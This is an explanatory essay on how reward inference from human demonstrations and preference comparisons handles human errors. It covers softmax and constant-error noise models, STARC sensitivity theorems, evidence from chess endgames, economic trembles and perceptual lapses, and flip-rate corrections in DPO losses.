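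Many error patterns satisfy the rule, including Gaussian noise added to the Q-values and softmax mixed with uniformly random choices, but a habit can break it. If a driver takes a familiar exit on 60% of trips although another exit is quicker, the learned reward will rank the familiar one higher.

Contamination that favours bad options reverses the learned ranking only when the options are nearly tied. Suppose 98% of choices follow softmax with β = 1 and the other 2% always go to the worse of two options. The worse option is chosen more often only if the true reward gap is below log(1/0.96), or about 0.04. An agent that follows the learned ranking therefore loses at most about 0.04 in reward on each such choice.

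Perdikis also simulated errors that recur in the same states, by altering randomly chosen action probabilities once and keeping the changes for all 200 demonstrations. This can make a wrong action as frequent as the best one, which breaks the rule. The inferred rewards deviated by at most about 35%, far less than with independent random steps, yet some agents failed to reach the goal even at a noise level of 0.05. Evidently, the size of the numerical error in a reward doesn't reliably predict whether an agent can use it.

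An agent that has to compare imperfect plans needs the whole ranking of policies by expected reward, and for this the theorem is much stricter. A softmax learner is sure to recover the ranking only if the demonstrator follows softmax too, though possibly with a different β. Two reward functions rank all policies alike only if they differ by some combination of three operations:

- multiplying every reward by the same positive number
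- potential shaping, which adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back, adjusted for discounting, when the agent leaves
- moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

The first multiplies all gaps between Q-values by the same factor, and the other two don't change the gaps, so no combination of the three can turn gaps of 4 and 40 minutes into two gaps of 4.6 minutes. By contrast, a wrong β only rescales the reward, which doesn't change any decisions.

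### Small changes in behaviour and large changes in reward

These theorems only classify reward functions as equivalent or not equivalent. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) instead measure how far apart two reward functions are, using a distance called STARC. They replace each reward function with the smallest one, in Euclidean length, that differs from it only by shaping and by moving reward between outcomes, then scale the result to length 1. The STARC distance is half the Euclidean distance between the two scaled results.

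The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. The formula gives about 0.71 for reward functions at right angles to each other, although the paper gives roughly 0.5. The distance times a constant that depends on the environment also bounds how much an agent can lose by optimising one reward when the other is true.

Suppose an epsilon-random demonstrator faces two states with two options each, and its choices don't affect what comes next. The true gaps between the options are 4 and 40 minutes, which scale to (0.10, 0.995) at unit length. The inferred gaps are equal and scale to (0.71, 0.71). Half the distance between these points is 0.34. With 100 such states, where the true gap in one is 1,000 times the gap in each of the others, half the distance is 0.67. The learned reward still identifies the best action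 in all 100 states, but it is almost as far from the true reward as an unrelated reward would be.

The main result of the 2024 paper concerns demonstrators who deviate slightly from the assumed model. A model is robust to such perturbations exactly when reward functions that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model, including softmax, has this property. An arbitrarily small perturbation can push the STARC distance between the true and the inferred reward above any threshold below 1. The proof assumes that the distance between policies is Euclidean or close to it, and that the candidate reward functions include all those of some fixed size.

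Two reward functions can be far apart even when they produce nearly the same behaviour. Suppose a softmax demonstrator with β = 1 chooses between options A and B, and the reward gap favours A by 0.02 in every state. The demonstrator picks A 50.5% of the time. If the gap favours B by the same amount, it picks A 49.5% of the time. The behaviour differs by one percentage point, but the two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1. Excluding very small reward functions does not rule out this case, because adding the same large bonus to every action makes both functions large without affecting any choice.

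The 2023 and 2024 results are consistent because both depend on whether a departure from softmax changes the most frequent action. The epsilon-random demonstrator may be far from softmax but still chooses the best action most often. The demonstrator in the near-tie is within one percentage point of softmax, but its choice probability crosses 50%, so its most frequent action changes. If people choose the best option 99% of the time in every state, a perturbation of one point can't reverse any ranking. The 2024 theorem is explicitly a worst-case result, and one bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove it. Near-ties can still matter a great deal, since a very careless demonstrator may choose the best action only about half the time even where the stakes are high.

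Inferred magnitudes are also sensitive to small differences in the error rate when errors are rare. Under softmax, an error rate of 1 in 100 implies a gap of 4.6, and 1 in 10,000 implies 9.2. The inferred loss doubles even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point. The learner would need hundreds of observations of a particular state to tell the two rates apart there, and tens of thousands to measure the lower rate with any accuracy.

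Replacing softmax with the epsilon-random model wouldn't solve this, because that model's error rate doesn't depend on magnitudes. The theorem doesn't cover the epsilon-random model, since it isn't continuous.

Other assumptions may be more sensitive to error than the noise model. Skalse and Abate prove that an arbitrarily small error in the discount rate or in the assumed dynamics also removes any guarantee of a STARC distance below 0.5. Reward shaping that cancels out under one discount rate leaves a remainder under another, and that remainder can be arbitrarily large.

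### When better human models give better rewards

Two years earlier, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(true probability / assumed probability) over the actions the demonstrator takes. They measured the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̂.

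Hong and colleagues also prove a negative result. For any assumed model and any data set of continuous actions, there is a demonstrator who is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, and for whom each observed action was the most likely one, but for whom the squared error in the learned reward is more than half the largest possible. They construct this demonstrator by raising the probability density in tiny intervals around the actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, which seems right because the intervals are so narrow that the demonstrator would almost never act inside them.

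Their positive theorem bounds the average error:

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[KL divergence in the visited states].

Halving the error in the human model halves the bound on the error in the reward. This result applies only if there is a unique best-fitting reward and the models satisfy strong log-concavity. Strong log-concavity means that the log-probability of every action, as a function of the reward parameters, curves downwards by at least a constant c under both the true and the assumed model.

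That last condition, that the log-probability curves downwards everywhere in θ, rules out the demonstrators who matter most for rare large errors, those who make a constant share of their choices at random. Under the condition, an error's pull on θ can't weaken as θ grows, but with these demonstrators the pull fades to zero. A purely epsilon-random demonstrator also leaves no unique best θ.

When stakes are high, KL divergence can also be large even if two models assign nearly the same probabilities. Suppose a demonstrator errs 1% of the time at stakes of Δ, measured in units of softmax noise. For large Δ, the demonstrator's divergence from softmax is about 0.01Δ − 0.06. It is 0.14 at Δ = 20 and 1.9 at Δ = 200, although the two models' probabilities never differ by more than one percentage point. Even where a bound of this kind holds, a rare catastrophic error therefore makes it loose.

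The experiments tested other kinds of error. In three small gridworlds, the learner inferred the reward for reaching a goal (the true value was 3) from demonstrators who either underestimated a 30% chance of slipping or were too short-sighted. In three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it inferred the position of the landing pad from data sets of 10,000 observations. Hong and colleagues also collected trajectories from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash too early, and trained a policy to imitate them. They then gradually changed the learner's model of the demonstrator from near-optimal play to this human policy. The error in the inferred reward fell as the model became more accurate, and the simulated biases showed the same pattern.

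This is decent evidence that modelling a systematic bias more accurately helps infer the reward. It is little evidence about occasional slips, because none of the simulated biases involved them and the human policy pooled everyone's trajectories. The learner also had to infer only one number, a goal reward between 1 and 4, so the candidates did not include pairs of opposites like those in the near-tie.

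Skalse and Abate later criticised the use of distance between parameters, under which a reward and its double count as different while a tiny reward and its negative count as nearly the same. They also objected that a unique best-fitting reward is rare in practice, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity holds. Hong and colleagues had already listed the distance measure and the uniqueness assumption as limitations of their work.

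### Why few data and shared weights make one error matter more

A wrong β is harmless in both of Skalse and Abate's papers, but Ghosal and colleagues found in earlier simulations that overestimating it does real damage. The set-up of those simulations explains the difference. An agent crosses a 10×10 grid whose cells come in four colours, and the reward consists of one weight per colour. The four weights always form a vector of length 1, so the learner can't compensate for a wrong β by rescaling the reward and can only change the colours' relative values. The learner also gets only five pieces of feedback for each reward it infers.

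In one simulation, the demonstrators were short-sighted and too focused on the most intense reward along the way. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. Regret was 0.37 with the default β = 1, 0.11 with a fitted β, and 0.05 with an exact model of the bias. The standard errors were around 0.1, so the last two figures are indistinguishable. Fitting β did not help when demonstrators overestimated the chance of good outcomes.

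A study with seven people had similar results. Fitting β helped when participants gave demonstrations through deliberately slippery controls, but made no difference for comparisons, which they answered almost perfectly.

When the assumed β was too low, the squared error of the weights rose but the regret did not. The learner again ranked the weights roughly correctly but got their magnitudes wrong, and the ranking was enough to cross the same grid without added regret.

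If an epsilon-random demonstrator with ε = 0.02 visits each state once, the learner sees the wrong action in 1% of the states and ranks the actions backwards there. With three visits per state, this happens in only about 3 states in 10,000, because the demonstrator must err on at least two of the three visits. When every state has a separate value, an error in one state doesn't affect the values inferred for the others.

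When choices share reward weights, a rare error in one kind of choice can reverse the learned preference in another. Suppose a driver would pay 20 dollars to save 40 minutes. The data contain 100 choices between routes that have the same toll but differ by 40 minutes, and 100 between routes that take the same time but differ by one dollar in toll. The driver makes one error in each set. A softmax learner with β = 1, one weight for time and one for money infers a reward gap of 4.6 in both cases, so it values 40 minutes at one dollar and would refuse a two-dollar toll to save that time. Without the single 40-minute error, maximum likelihood would have put no upper limit on the value of time.

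More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the error rates would stay at 1% and the model would still fit perfectly. Improving the estimate requires choices that trade time against money directly. Suppose the data also include 100 offers to save 40 minutes for five dollars, and the driver accepts 99. The estimate rises to about 6.40 dollars, still only a third of the true value.

With the third kind of choice, no pair of prices can reproduce all three error rates. Skalse and Abate extend their theorems to restricted reward functions, such as weighted sums of features, but only when some candidate matches the behaviour exactly, which none does here. The mismatch is visible in the data, because the fitted model predicts errors in 6% of the toll-only choices, 2% of the offers and about 1 in 46 million of the 40-minute choices, while the driver's actual rate is 1% in all three.

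## Finding out how often people make costly errors

The toll example assumed that the driver got 1% of choices wrong, whatever the stakes. Ordinary demonstrations make it hard to tell whether real people do this, because nobody knows the true reward and an odd choice may reflect an unusual preference rather than an error. The best evidence comes from tasks in which someone other than the chooser knows the right answer.

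### Blunders in solved chess endgames

Chess players want to win, and computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces by working backwards from finished games. The solution, called a tablebase, gives the result of each position if both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared the tablebase with the moves people made in about 200 million amateur games from the Free Internet Chess Server and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. Leaving out positions in which the player to move was already losing left 24.6 million decisions by amateurs and 880,000 by top players.

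A blunder here is a move that worsens the player's result under perfect play, for example from a win to a draw. A position's blunder potential is the share of its legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them turn a win into a draw or a loss, the blunder potential is 0.5, and a player who moved at random would blunder half the time.

Real players did much better than that. Their blunder rates roughly followed a formula in which a player is c times as likely to pick any particular sound move as any particular blunder. With n legal moves, of which b are blunders,

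P(blunder) = b / (c(n − b) + b).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the amateurs and c ≈ 100 for the top players. When half the available moves are blunders, the formula predicts that amateurs blunder 6% of the time and top players 1%, so even experts sometimes make game-changing errors in these positions.

A constant share of uniformly random moves can't be the main cause of the blunders. It would make the blunder rate proportional to the blunder potential, so the rate would be nine times as high at a potential of 0.9 as at 0.1. For the amateurs, the fitted curve rises from 0.7% to 38%, a factor of about 50. A small share of the moves could still be uniformly random.

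The data can't show whether errors vanish as the stakes grow. Every blunder changes the game's result, so there are no small errors to compare with the large ones, and Anderson and colleagues count a win that becomes a draw the same as a win that becomes a loss. Separating these two kinds of blunder would allow a crude test. If c is 15 for a blunder that loses half a point, softmax predicts 15², or 225, for one that loses a full point, while a constant error rate would give the same c for both. The test would need positions of similar difficulty, since a move that loses outright may be easier to recognise as bad.

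Blunders depended more on the position than on the player. Blunder rates fell smoothly as players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess strength, went up. But among amateurs, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential changed the blunder rate more than a difference of 600 rating points did, even though a 400-point advantage is enough to score about 91% against an opponent. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3. In a sample with equal numbers of blunders and sound moves, a classifier given only information about the position identified 75% correctly, compared with 55% for one given only the players' ratings and 53% for one given only the time left on the clock.

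In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate hardly changed while a player had more than about ten seconds left, then rose sharply in the last few seconds. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, presumably because they were unsure what to do. A learner therefore shouldn't treat a slow, hesitant action as a careful one.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. Anderson and colleagues rule out deliberate risk-taking in their examples, because the player had a forced win and could do no worse than draw. A model in which skill only reduces noise can't produce this pattern. Perhaps the stronger players had learned a rule that fails in these positions.

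The chess error rates are a poor guide to how often someone makes errors when driving home or loading a dishwasher, since endgames against the clock are unusually hard. The finding that errors depend heavily on the situation is more likely to apply to these tasks. A learner that fits one error rate per demonstrator may miss most of the variation, and it would be worth checking whether the rate depends on how many of the available actions are bad.

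### Trembles in choices between gambles

Economists call a completely random choice a tremble. *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice* (Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden, 2002) compares the constant-error model, which adds trembles, with two other explanations of why people choose inconsistently between gambles. In the random-preference model, people's tastes vary from one choice to the next, but people always follow their current taste. In the Fechner model, tastes are fixed and noise disturbs the comparison of values, as in Gaussian perturbation.

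The data came from two samples of 46 people each. Each person made 90 choices, for a total of 8,280. The best-fitting model combined random preferences, a tremble and rank-dependent theory, in which the weight of an outcome depends on its probability and its rank among the possible outcomes. This allows people to give extra weight to the best or worst case.

The random-preference model needs something like a tremble. If one gamble pays more than another whatever happens, nobody who prefers more money would want the worse one, so the model gives that choice a probability of zero. A single such choice would then make the likelihood of the whole record zero, which is the most extreme form of the catastrophic-error problem.

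In the best-fitting model, the tremble rate was the same whatever the options were, but it fell as people gained experience. A learner that measures the rate on a demonstrator's first attempts will therefore probably overestimate it for later ones.

The estimated tremble also depends on the rest of the model. Unless one gamble is better in every respect, no one knows which choice was right, and any choice that the assumed preferences don't explain can be counted as a tremble. The finding applies best to people who compare pairs of options for a learner, because their task is almost the same. It's weaker evidence about demonstrations, in which people act continuously and can often correct a mistake.

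#### Testing for a tremble

*Testing for the Presence of a Tremble in Economic Experiments* (Moffatt and Peters, 2001) adapts the three classical likelihood-based tests to check for a tremble, and extends the method to repeated choices by the same people. One of the three, the likelihood-ratio test, compares a model's fit with and without a tremble, using twice the difference in log-likelihood as the test statistic. Because the probability of a tremble can't be negative, the usual 5% cutoff of 3.84 is too strict, and the correct one in large samples is 2.71.

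In the earlier record of 200 route choices, the driver made 12 errors in 100 choices with four minutes at stake and one error in 100 with 40 minutes at stake. The log-likelihood is −52.7 for softmax alone and −42.3 for softmax with a tremble, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 20.8. If the driver had made no errors with 40 minutes at stake, the best-fitting tremble and the statistic would both have been zero.

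The test shows that softmax can't account for the large error, but a tremble may not be the right remedy, because the Cauchy model, which has no tremble, also reaches −42.3. Telling the two models apart would require choices with much higher stakes. At 400 minutes, the tremble model still predicts errors 1% of the time, while the Cauchy model predicts them about 0.12% of the time.

### Lapses on easy judgements

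Psychologists who study perception have long known that people get some very easy questions wrong. Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017), in *Psychophysical measurements in children*, define the lapse rate as the proportion of trials on which a participant fails to respond or responds at random. With two options, a lapse rate of ε leaves an error rate of ε/2 on the easiest trials, as in the earlier mixture of softmax and random choices. *Four Theorems on the Psychometric Function* explains that lapses compress the curve relating accuracy to stimulus strength, so that it levels off below 100%.

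Researchers can estimate the lapse rate by including catch trials, which are questions so easy that any error is probably a lapse. Manning, Jones and colleagues (2018), in *Psychophysics with children*, asked 70 children aged six to nine and 19 adults which of two patterns of moving dots was faster. Each participant did the task under three testing procedures, each with 16 randomly placed catch trials in which one pattern moved more than five times as fast as the other. Most error rates on these trials were zero, though children made more errors than adults.

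Lapse rates vary widely between people. According to Witton and colleagues, they rarely reach 5% in trained adults, whereas 350 schoolchildren in an earlier study got 19% of easy catch trials wrong. If all those errors came from guessing between two answers, the children guessed on 38% of the trials.

A model without lapses can only fit errors on easy trials by adding noise to every trial, just as one large error lowered the softmax β for every choice. In simulations by Manning and colleagues, lapses biased estimates of the threshold, the smallest difference in speed that a person can reliably detect. The bias was smaller when they fitted the whole curve, with the lapse rate as a free parameter, than when they took the estimates directly from standard adaptive procedures.

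The bias can also create a spurious discovery. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained 17 rats to judge whether a stream of clicks, flashes or both was faster or slower than 12.5 events per second. If the noise has standard deviation σ_A for clicks and σ_V for flashes, the lowest possible noise with both is

σ = 1 / √(1/σ_A² + 1/σ_V²).

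The rats appeared to do better than this theoretical limit when the researchers ignored lapses, assumed one lapse rate for all three conditions, or capped the rate at 10%. When each condition could have its own lapse rate, the rats' performance was indistinguishable from the limit.

The rats lapsed on 21% of trials with only clicks and 17% of trials with only flashes, but on only 6% of trials with both. Ignoring lapses therefore exaggerated the noise most when the rats had only clicks or only flashes, which made the theoretical limit look easier to beat than it was.

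The failure of the 10% cap matters in practice because such caps are common. Manning and colleagues used one, and so did *Enhancing simulations with intra-subject variability for improved psychophysical assessments*. The equivalent mistake in reward inference would be to assume the same error rate for every demonstrator and situation, or to rule out high rates in advance, and then attribute the resulting misfit to the person's values.

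### What happens when the stakes change

Lapses show that some errors remain however easy the question is, but an easier question doesn't necessarily have higher stakes. A rat loses the same drop of water whether the trial it gets wrong is easy or hard. A softmax chooser who identified the stimulus perfectly would still make errors at a steady rate, because a right answer is never worth more than that drop. To find out whether lapses depend on what is at stake, an experimenter has to vary the reward.

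Pisupati and colleagues normally gave 24 microlitres of water for a correct choice on either side. When they raised the reward for correctly identifying fast streams to 36 microlitres, lapses on fast streams became less common, and when they lowered it to 16, those lapses became more common. Lapses on slow streams didn't change either time. In a third experiment, they rewarded wrong answers to fast streams half the time, and lapses on fast streams also became more common.

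These results count against a constant error rate, which would not have changed. They also count against inattention, because a rat that had missed the stimulus couldn't have adjusted its behaviour for fast streams only. Pisupati and colleagues argue that the rats were exploring. A rat that is unsure how much reward each choice gives sometimes tries the one that looks worse, and does so less often when the better one clearly gives more. Their model is a form of softmax in which β falls as the rat becomes less certain of the values.

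The experiments were small, with three rats for each change in the amount of water and five for the third experiment, and the amount changed only by a factor of 1.5. On 6% of trials, a light showed the rats which side had the water, but they still went to the wrong side between 0.3% and 1.1% of the time. The change in reward had no clear effect on this error rate, which looks much closer to truly constant than the lapse rate does.

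A person demonstrating a familiar task has little to explore, so they probably resemble the rats on the trials with the light. Someone who is still learning the controls might press a button just to see what it does. An algorithm that infers a reward will draw the wrong conclusion if it treats this as a failed attempt to maximise reward, regardless of which tail its noise model has.

People also make reasoning errors when the stakes are much higher. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi tasks known to produce such errors, including neglecting base rates and trusting a wrong first intuition. The highest payment on offer was 100 times the usual laboratory payment and more than a month's income. At those stakes, students took 40% longer to respond, but their performance improved only slightly or not at all. Experts had predicted larger improvements.

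This is hard to reconcile with softmax and a fixed β. Suppose students get 30% of two-option questions wrong at ordinary stakes. If a hundredfold payment is worth a hundred times as much to them, softmax predicts fewer than one error in 10³⁶ questions. If it is worth only ten times as much, softmax still predicts only about one error in 4,800.

However, the errors in these tasks are mostly misunderstandings. Higher stakes make people try harder, but that helps little if they don't know they are reasoning badly. Demonstrators with false beliefs will also make costly errors at any stakes. A driver who doesn't know that a bridge has closed will head towards it even on the way to hospital, and will do so again on the next trip. So an error rate that stays level as stakes rise doesn't by itself show that the errors are random. They may recur in the same situations and reverse the learned ranking,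 like the driver's habit of taking a familiar exit.

### How to measure the floor

To measure the floor in a particular group of demonstrators, a researcher needs easy choices with known answers. One way to get them is to give people a reward function to follow, as Ghosal and colleagues did to calibrate β. Another is to offer options of which one is better in every respect. (Fitting an error rate to preference data without known answers is also possible, but it relies on the rest of the model being right.)

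An experiment should vary the stakes while keeping the difficulty the same. With routes, it would be better to show the same pair and change the payment for choosing correctly, say from ten cents to ten dollars, than to increase the difference in travel time. A 40-minute difference raises the stakes, but it is also easier to notice than a four-minute one. The experiment should scatter the test choices among ordinary ones, as in the study by Manning and colleagues, so that tiredness and distraction affect both.

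The researcher can then plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale against the stakes. At high stakes, softmax produces a falling straight line, and Gaussian perturbation produces a curve that falls more and more steeply. With a power-law tail, the curve falls less and less steeply, and with a constant error rate, it levels off at a floor. With k options, the share of random choices ε is k/(k − 1) times the floor, which is twice the floor for two options.

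People may make no errors in the highest-stakes choices observed, but this is consistent with a range of true error rates. If the true error rate is p, the probability of seeing no errors in n independent choices is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly exp(−np). This falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Ruling out an error rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 choices without an error.

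| High-stakes choices | Upper bound after no errors | Upper bound after one error |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17% | 26% |
| 20 | 14% | 22% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% |

The first row applies to the 16 catch trials in each of Manning's procedures. A participant who got all 16 right could still have an error rate of 17%, which means a lapse rate of 34%. The second row matches the size of Ghosal's calibration, which had 20 answers per person. Even if all 20 had been easy high-stakes choices, a perfect score would not have ruled out an error rate of 10%.

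Pooling data from several people gives a tighter bound, but only on their average error rate. If ten demonstrators each make 30 choices without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 1% for the group and about 10% for any one of them. The group bound also assumes that errors are independent. If one person in 50 always guesses between two options and the others never err, the average error rate is 1%, but a sample of ten people would probably include no guessers.

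Repeating some of the questions also helps to distinguish random slips from misunderstandings. Someone who slips at random 1% of the time will get the same question wrong twice in about one case in 10,000, while someone who has misunderstood it will get it wrong nearly every time. Random slips belong in the noise model, but accounting for misunderstandings requires a better model of what the person believes.

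No experiment can expose people to real catastrophes, so the plot always stops short of them. A driver in a simulator knows that nobody will die if the car goes off a cliff, and may take less care than on a real road. The error floor measured in a simulator could well be too high. It could also be too low if participants concentrate harder during a short experiment than on their daily commute.

Even a very low floor on the error rate can matter in a long demonstration. With 100 high-stakes decisions and an independent error rate of 1% for each, 63% of demonstrations would contain at least one costly error. At a rate of 0.1%, about 10% would. Ruling out a rate that low takes about 3,000 choices.

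## Adding a constant error rate to the likelihood

The simplest way to allow for such errors is to use the mixture of softmax and random choices from the two-stakes example. With k options, its formula is

P(choice) = (1 − ε) × softmax(choice) + ε/k.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used a constant error rate in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. The learner fitted a Bradley-Terry model but assumed a 10% chance that the person answers uniformly at random. They argue that human raters have a constant probability of error, which doesn't fall to zero even when the difference in reward is extreme. With two options, the predicted error rate is therefore always at least 5%.

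Christiano and colleagues don't say where the 10% comes from. They tested several other parts of the method by removing them, but not this one, so we can't tell from the experiments how much it helped. On most of the Atari games, human answers were about as useful as error-free simulated ones or slightly less so. They list labelling errors as one possible cause of the shortfall, along with disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling.

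### Fitting the rate to human comparisons

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, fitted ε to data instead of fixing it. Their participants compared short clips of a delivery van on a grid. The reward is +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for an ordinary move. The final data set has 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

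Adding a constant share of random answers, ε, to the model made no difference to how well it predicted held-out answers. Knox and colleagues measured prediction by the average negative log-likelihood, which is 0.693 for pure guessing. It was 0.620 when the model assumed that people compare the rewards earned within each clip, 0.573 when it assumed that they compare how far each clip falls short of the best possible driving, and 0.548 for a weighted combination of the components of both. Adding ε left all three figures unchanged to three decimals, whether the fit started from 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5, so the assumption about what people compare mattered more than ε did. The paper does not report the fitted values of ε.

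But this is weak evidence about large errors, because Knox and colleagues had already excluded the people who made them. They removed 58 of the 143 participants for doing too poorly on a test of whether they understood the task. They also removed all the answers from another 35, who passed the test but at least once preferred a clip in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it doesn't. Knox and colleagues interpret this preference as poor understanding or inattention, which is plausible. Still, 35 of the 85 people who passed the test, or 41%, made an error with a penalty dozens of times that of an ordinary move.

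Each person compared 40 to 50 pairs. If errors were independent and equally likely for everyone, the error rate on pairs with a crash must have been at least 1% for 41% of people to be excluded, and about 5% if only ten of the pairs showed a crash. The remaining 50 people made no such errors, because anyone who did was excluded, so there was little left for a constant error rate to explain. Excluding people is a reasonable alternative to modelling their errors, but it also discards all the good answers of anyone who made a single error.

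### How the mixture discounts an error

In the two-stakes example, the mixture with ε = 0.02 gave an estimate of θ = 2.07. An error can come from the softmax part, with probability 0.98 × p(−xθ) at stakes xθ, or from a random choice that lands on the wrong option, with probability 0.01. Dividing the second probability by the sum of the two gives the probability that an observed error was random.

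| Stakes | Error from softmax | Error from a random choice | Probability that an error was random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 11% | 1% | 8% |
| 8 minutes | 1.5% | 1% | 39% |
| 12 minutes | 0.20% | 1% | 84% |
| 16 minutes | 0.025% | 1% | 98% |
| 40 minutes | 1 in a billion | 1% | almost 100% |

The mixture therefore discounts only errors that softmax finds implausible.

These probabilities directly determine how strongly an error pulls on the estimate. If q is the probability that the error was random, differentiating the log-likelihood gives

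pull under the mixture = (1 − q) × pull under softmax.

At four minutes, this only reduces the pull from 0.89 to 0.81, but at 40 minutes it removes almost all of it.

Since q depends on θ, the discount depends on the current estimate of θ. When training starts with all gaps near zero, no answer looks implausible and every answer counts. A badly wrong starting point causes more trouble. At θ = −10, the model treats the driver as strongly preferring slower routes, so it attributes nearly all of the good choices to chance. The record without the large error then pulls θ upwards with a strength of only 0.4, compared with almost 1,100 under softmax. Starting from a small θ or an ordinary softmax fit is safer.

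### Random answers and flipped labels

A random answer to a comparison is right half the time, whereas a flip always reverses the answer. If a share δ of labels is flipped and p is the softmax probability of preferring A, the probability that the data record A as preferred is

(1 − δ)p + δ(1 − p) = (1 − 2δ)p + δ.

With δ = ε/2, this is exactly the mixture. The 10% random answers that Christiano and colleagues assumed are equivalent to 5% flipped labels, and no amount of data from two-option comparisons could distinguish them. The two models give slightly different probabilities for the cause of a particular error. In the two-stakes example, a four-minute error has an 8% probability of being random under the mixture and a 7% probability of being a flip under the label-flip model. Papers often write ε for either quantity, so it's easy to be off by a factor of two when copying a value. The equivalence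 doesn't hold with three or more options, because a label can then be wrong in more than one way.

### Three losses for a known flip rate

For language models, three ways of using a flip rate in DPO look like variations on the same idea, but they respond very differently to a large error. Let u be the reward gap in favour of the answer recorded as preferred, so that u is negative when the model disagrees with the label. Ordinary DPO minimises ℓ(u) = −log p(u), summed over the comparisons. The alternatives are:

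- the exact flip likelihood, −log[(1 − δ)p(u) + δp(−u)]
- conservative DPO, (1 − δ)ℓ(u) + δℓ(−u)
- robust DPO, [(1 − δ)ℓ(u) − δℓ(−u)] / (1 − 2δ).

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute conservative DPO to Mitchell (2023) and robust DPO to Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), and explain how both relate to the exact likelihood. Conservative DPO, also known as label smoothing, amounts to replacing each label with a soft one that gives the recorded answer a weight of 1 − δ. Its loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, because the negative logarithm of an average is never larger than the average of the negative logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Robust DPO is an unbiased correction, meaning that if a share δ of labels is flipped at random, its loss, averaged over the possible flips, equals the ordinary DPO loss on the clean labels.

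The identity ℓ(−u) = ℓ(u) + u makes the difference easy to see:

conservative DPO = ℓ(u) + δu

robust DPO = ℓ(u) − δu/(1 − 2δ)

Conservative DPO and robust DPO each add a term linear in u to the ordinary DPO loss. The term penalises large gaps in conservative DPO and rewards them in robust DPO. Because it is linear, it adds the same amount to the gradient of every comparison, so it can't make an error's influence shrink as the error becomes more extreme. As u goes to minus infinity, the weight on a comparison approaches 0 only under the exact likelihood. It approaches 1 under ordinary DPO, 1 − δ under conservative DPO and (1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ), which is slightly more than 1, under robust DPO.

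The table shows the estimate of θ under each of the four losses for the two-stakes record when none, one or two of the 100 high-stakes choices are wrong. Here δ = 0.01 and the high stakes are 10θ.

| Loss | No large error | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO (softmax) | 1.99 | 1.27 | 0.77 |
| Exact flip likelihood | 2.07 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.22 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Robust DPO | 4.57 | 2.07 | 1.30 |

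Conservative DPO does worse here than no correction. With δ = 0.01, smoothing treats 100 correct high-stakes choices as 99 correct ones and one error, so a perfect record leads to almost the same estimate as ordinary DPO gets from a record with a real error. Smoothing is a sensible guard against overconfidence, but it limits every gap. The loss on a single comparison is smallest at u = log 99, or about 4.6, and is larger at a gap of 20.

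Robust DPO in effect subtracts the one flip expected among 100 choices. If the record contains exactly one large error, the subtraction cancels it, and the estimate matches the one from the exact likelihood. If the record is perfect, the correction subtracts an error that isn't there, which pushes θ up to 4.57. With high stakes above 11θ, or 44 minutes, the perfect record has no finite estimate. The correction is right on average, which is useful when a data set contains thousands of flips at similar stakes. It offers no protection against one rare error, and the estimate depends heavily on whether that error occurred.

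A practical advantage of the losses based on straight lines is that they are convex when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because ℓ(u) is convex and stays convex after adding a line. There are therefore no flat regions or false minima to get stuck in. The exact likelihood does not have this advantage, as the start at θ = −10 showed.

### Simulated mistakes in B-Pref

Researchers usually test how well algorithms cope with errors by simulating the errors, because then they know the true reward. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of this kind, with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Six simulated teachers compare clips. One always picks the clip with more reward, and each of the others has a single flaw. The "Mistake" teacher picks the clip with less reward in 10% of comparisons, which makes it an epsilon-random chooser with ε = 0.2. Another teacher follows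 softmax with β = 1.

Lee and colleagues tested two reward-learning algorithms that both use a plain Bradley-Terry model. The algorithms did fairly well with teachers whose answers were correct, but often did poorly with the Mistake and softmax teachers. Label smoothing helped only marginally in a test on one walking task, with 500 comparisons and five runs.

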